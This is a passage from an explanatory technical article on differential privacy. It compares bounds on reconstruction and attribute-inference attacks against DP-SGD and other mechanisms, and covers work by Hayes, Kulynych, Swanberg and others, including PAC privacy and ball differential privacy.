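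Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) disagree in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect her record and, because Byron inherited some of them, his record too. Changing her genes could therefore affect the published result twice as much as ε allows for one record. But if someone altered only the form she handed in, Byron's form would stay the same, and the effect on the result would stay within ε. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy limits the causal effect of a record on the release, even when records are correlated. It does not limit how strongly the release is associated with a fact about Ada.

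In the earlier example of identical twins, two "yes" answers raised the probability that they carry the trait from 0.10 to 0.50, which multiplies the odds by 9. Without the first twin's record, the second twin's "yes" would still have raised the probability to 0.25, which multiplies the odds by 3. The first twin's record accounts only for the remaining factor of 3, which is what e^ε allows.

The third approach, from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, compares the attacker's posterior with and without one person's record, and it also works when records are correlated. Leaving out the record changes the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the posterior probability of any dataset changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* gives similar guarantees for other versions of differential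 privacy, also without assuming that records are independent.

The two sides agree on the mathematics. The causal reading answers Ada's question if she is deciding only whether to hand in her own form. It is less useful to a hospital that already holds both records and wants to know what an outsider could learn about the family. The hospital could treat each family as a single record and add enough noise to hide all of it. It could also use a definition that accounts for correlations, such as Pufferfish privacy, but it would then need to know what they are.

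### Reconstruction robustness

The odds bound applies to one candidate and one release. To cover whole attacks, Balle and colleagues introduced reconstruction robustness. The target z comes from the attacker's prior π, the mechanism runs on z together with the known records u, and the attacker R turns the release into a guess. The mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every u and every R,

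$$P_{z,\,r}\big[\mathrm{error}(z, R(r)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma$$

This means that no informed attacker can get within η of the target with probability greater than γ. The data holder chooses how to measure the error. For a photograph of a car, the error might depend only on the digits on the number plate. The prior-only baseline κ is the success rate of the best fixed guess.

Pure differential privacy limits γ to κe^ε. If the model is trained without the target's record, the release contains nothing about the target, so the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the record multiplies the probability of any set of releases by at most e^ε, so it raises the attack's success rate by at most that factor. This argument uses the add-remove version of differential privacy. The last column of the table gives the odds bound for the replace-one version.

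| Equally likely candidates | ε | Baseline times e^ε | Odds bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 3 | No limit (2.0) | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 10 | No limit (2.2) | 0.69 |

With ten candidates, the simple product exceeds 1 once ε passes 2.3, so it doesn't limit the posterior. It is still useful at ε = 5 when there are 10,000 candidates, as for a four-digit number plate.

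### The shortlist attack on DP-SGD

In their 2023 paper on DP-SGD, Hayes and colleagues found a much sharper bound by working directly with the noise instead of with ε. Write ν for the distribution of releases without the target's record and μ for the distribution with it. An attack with baseline κ succeeds on a set of releases that has probability at most κ under ν. The bound is the highest probability that any such set can have under μ:

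$$\gamma = \sup\{P_\mu[E] : P_\nu[E] \le \kappa\}$$

For DP-SGD, they show that it is enough to consider a simple worst case with one number per training step. Each number is noise with standard deviation σ. If the training data include the target record, the number also goes up by 1 with probability q, the chance that the record enters the batch. One can estimate the bound by drawing many samples of noise alone and ranking them by how much more likely they would be with the target present.

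If every record takes part in all T steps, the bound has a simple formula. With Φ for the share of a standard normal curve below a given point, it is

$$\gamma = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \sqrt{T}/\sigma\big)$$

For 100 steps with σ = 10, the attacker's chance of picking the right record out of ten can rise from 0.10 to at most 0.39.

To check whether an attacker could get near the bound, Hayes and colleagues designed a prior-aware attack. It assumes an informed attacker who has narrowed the target down to a shortlist of equally likely candidates and sees the noisy gradient from every step. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records from each noisy gradient. For each candidate, they then compute the clipped gradient it would have produced at each step, take its dot product with what remains of the observed gradient, and add up the dot products over all steps. The attacker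 guesses the candidate with the highest total.

This is effectively a MAP guess. With Gaussian noise and a uniform prior, the MAP guess is the candidate whose gradients are closest to the observed ones. If clipping has given all the candidates' gradients the same length, the closest candidate also has the highest total.

The main test used DP-SGD to train only the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, after the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. With ten candidates, the attack came very close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. An older bound, which Balle and colleagues derived from a different summary of the noise, ruled out nothing at ε = 10 or 100. On handwritten digits, the new bound was fairly tight with up to about 1,000 candidates and ε below 10. It was looser with more candidates and larger ε.

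The shortlist made a big difference. Hayes and colleagues also tried an attack that used the same gradients but built the image from scratch. It began to work well only once ε reached somewhere between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

### The same ε with different risks

In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues varied the sampling rate q and adjusted the noise each time to keep ε at 4. They fixed δ at 0.00001 and the number of steps at 100. The attacker again had ten candidates.

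| Sampling rate | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 0.20 | About 0.15 |
| 0.99 | About 0.35 | About 0.32 |

The attack's gain over the baseline of 0.10 was more than four times as large in the second case, although both models have the same formal guarantee. Bounds based on ε alone can't show this difference. At ε = 4, the baseline times e^ε is 5.5, which is above 1 and so places no limit on a probability, and the odds bound allows a success rate of up to 0.86.

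One likely reason is that a rarely sampled record is often never used in training. At a sampling rate of 0.01, a record has a 37 percent chance of appearing in none of the 100 batches, in which case the attacker can only guess. When δ is tiny, ε mostly reflects the strongest evidence that could turn up in very unlucky runs, whereas the average success of an attacker with a shortlist depends on ordinary runs. A developer who uses DP-SGD should therefore publish the sampling rate, noise level and number of steps along with ε, so that others can calculate the risk from a particular attack.

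### Several kinds of attack and several targets

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to other mechanisms and attacks. Suppose the best possible membership attack by an informed attacker flags 35 percent of members when it flags 10 percent of non-members. Then, by the paper's result, no attack with a baseline success rate of 10 percent can succeed more than 35 percent of the time, whether the attacker wants to single out a person, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record.

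Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from ε puts the attacker's worst-case gain over the baseline at more than 99 percentage points. The older method of Balle and colleagues gives 73 points, and the new one gives 52. When Kulynych and colleagues set the noise to meet a fixed level of risk, they needed about 20 percent less noise than with earlier methods. In one text-classification task, this raised accuracy from 52 to 70 percent.

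For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their bound on the attacker's gain is practically zero. This offers little reassurance, because always guessing "healthy" is right 99.99 percent of the time, and even an attack that identified every patient would gain only 0.01 percentage points. The bound is more informative for a secret with 10,000 equally likely values. If the census noise roughly follows a normal curve, a worst-case gain of 52 points means that an attacker could guess such a secret correctly about 1 percent of the time, up from 0.01 percent.

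Swanberg and colleagues bound the success of attacks on many people at once, provided the people's secrets are independent. Under pure differential privacy, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given number than if each guess succeeded independently with the probability given by the odds bound. Suppose 1,000 people each have a random four-digit code and ε is 5. An attacker who makes one guess per person can expect to get at most about 15 codes right, compared with 0.1 by pure guessing, and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting more than 30.

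They also compared a version of their bound for noisy training with the best possible attack on a simple mechanism that adds Gaussian noise. For random secrets, the attack almost reached the bound. For passwords and names, it fell short, so the true risk may be lower than the bound. The bound was still substantially tighter than Kulynych and colleagues' bound at every privacy level they compared.

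### Records with many dimensions

An attacker reconstructing a photograph has no short list of candidates to choose from, so other researchers have studied how large the attacker's error must be. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, use a version of differential privacy with a budget ρ instead of ε. A ρ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001. They show that the release can carry at most ρ nats of information about the target, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. An attacker who needs much more information than that to determine the record can't reconstruct it accurately.

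Suppose the record consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal curve. Guessing zero for all of them gives an average squared error of 1 per number. For any mechanism with budget ρ and any informed attacker, the theorem then simplifies to

$$\text{average squared error} \ge e^{-2\rho/d}$$

The table shows this minimum for a record with as many numbers as a small colour photograph and for one with only 50.

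| Budget ρ | d = 3,072 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 3,072 | 0.14 | Practically 0 |

Real photographs are closer to the second column than their pixel count suggests, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove a matching result for data that vary in only s directions, with s in place of d. A data holder who based the privacy budget on the pixel count could therefore choose one that is far too large.

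They also give an attack on linear regression in which the developer adds noise to the finished parameters. It succeeds once the budget is well above this effective dimension. As in the earlier bonus example, the attacker adds up the gradients of the known records to find the gradient of the missing one. Because the parameters are noisy, the answer is approximate, and its squared error, relative to the size of the record, shrinks roughly in proportion to d/ρ. Although the limit on accuracy applies to every mechanism, the attack is proven to work only against this one, given well-behaved data, enough training records and suitable settings, so a neural network with the same budget might be harder to attack.

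Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate a similar limit for DP-SGD on real images. They express it as the attacker's typical error divided by the error of the prior-only guess, which here is the average of all images, so a ratio of 1 means the release did not help the attacker. Their attacker sees the parameters after every step and knows the other training records and the population the records came from.

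At ε = 8, the lower bound on the ratio ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across four image datasets. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the bound was still 0.513 at ε = 16, where the classifier was 96.1 percent accurate, one percentage point below the model without privacy. With an error measure designed to match human perception, the bound was 0.588. These bounds hold with 95 percent confidence, and the tested attacks stayed above them on average.

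However, the limits apply to the population average, and some individual images were reconstructed more accurately than the limit. We also cannot tell from a ratio of 0.513 whether a face would be recognisable. Bourne and Allison also note that equal values of ε do not necessarily give equal protection against reconstruction, which agrees with the sampling-rate experiment.

### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy directly in terms of an attacker's chance of guessing private data. The name comes from probably approximately correct learning, a theory of when learning from examples succeeds. The data holder specifies the distribution that the data come from and what counts as a successful guess. The mechanism is private if no attacker who knows the distribution and the mechanism can succeed with more than a stated probability.

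Their main theorem compares the best success rate p after the release with the prior-only baseline κ:

$$p\log\frac{p}{\kappa} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\kappa} \le I$$

Here I is the mutual information between the data and the release, in nats. The theorem covers any kind of guess, so the data holder only has to limit I. A computer can do this automatically by running the mechanism on many random samples of the data, measuring how much the results vary in each direction, and adding more noise where they vary more. Nobody has to work out the worst case by hand, which is often the hardest part of a differential privacy proof. The noise also doesn't have to grow with the number of dimensions.

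A bound on the mutual information I gives a guarantee that holds only on average. With I = 0.1, an attacker whose baseline is 0.10 can reach a success rate of at most 0.26. But if the baseline is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 2.3 percent, more than 200 times the baseline. Pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1 would allow an increase of only 11 percent. Large increases can occur under the looser limit. For example, a mechanism that publishes a four-digit code in full 1 percent of the time, and otherwise publishes nothing, has a mutual information of only 0.09 nats. Kasiviswanathan and Smith reject definitions based on mutual information for this reason.

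PAC privacy's guarantee depends on the assumed distribution, so it can fail against an attacker who knows more than that distribution captures, such as an informed attacker. Differential privacy implies PAC privacy under suitable assumptions about the prior, but PAC privacy does not generally imply differential privacy.

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to adapt image generators to private photographs. The researchers trained a small add-on to a public model and added noise to it once, at the end, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every step. At the same calculated level of reconstruction privacy, their images were typically better than those from DP-SGD, and classifiers trained on them were more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours PAC privacy because they had to translate the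 DP-SGD guarantee into PAC privacy terms. They acknowledge that such translations are loose, so DP-SGD may have used more noise than it needed. DP-SGD also gave a stronger guarantee, which the comparison did not count.

### Large ε when only reconstruction matters

A large ε has clear advantages for data holders who don't need to hide who is in the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hayes and colleagues, the model was 62 percent accurate at ε = 1 and 89 percent at ε = 10, compared with 94 percent without differential privacy. Swanberg and colleagues note that values of ε from 100 to a billion have stopped leading reconstruction attacks on models trained with DP-SGD. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite evidence that even a very large ε can protect better than defences with no formal guarantee. Those defences may be the realistic alternative if a small ε would make the model too inaccurate to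 use.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack or a better-informed attacker may succeed. The attack that built images from scratch made ε = 100 look safe for CIFAR-10, while the attack with a shortlist did nearly as well as the theory allows. The newer bounds are better evidence because they cover every attack that fits their assumptions.

Even these bounds protect only secrets that are hard to guess. At ε = 10, the bound of Swanberg and colleagues allows near-certain recovery of the most common password or name. A limit on the error for a whole photograph may also give little protection to a single detail in it. If 10 percent of people in the photographs wear glasses, the odds bound at ε = 10 allows an attacker to become more than 99.9 percent sure that the target does. Swanberg and colleagues warn against using their results as a blanket reason to weaken protection.

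A data holder who cares only about reconstruction can also change which datasets count as neighbours. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) requires the mechanism to hide a change in a record only if the old and new values are within a chosen distance of each other. If salaries range from 0 to 1,000 and a company wants to hide differences of up to 10, it can publish the total with a hundredth of the usual noise. An attacker might then learn that someone earns about 500 rather than 50, which may already reveal too much, but could not easily narrow the salary down much further.

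A large ε is easiest to defend when membership is public, every secret is long and random, and the data holder has calculated a bound for the most exposed person as well as for the average. The second condition is the hardest to guarantee over time. At ε = 5, an attacker with no other information can identify a four-digit number plate at most 1.5 percent of the time. If a witness later narrows the possibilities to ten cars, that bound rises to 94 percent, and the data holder can't withdraw the model from people who have already downloaded it.
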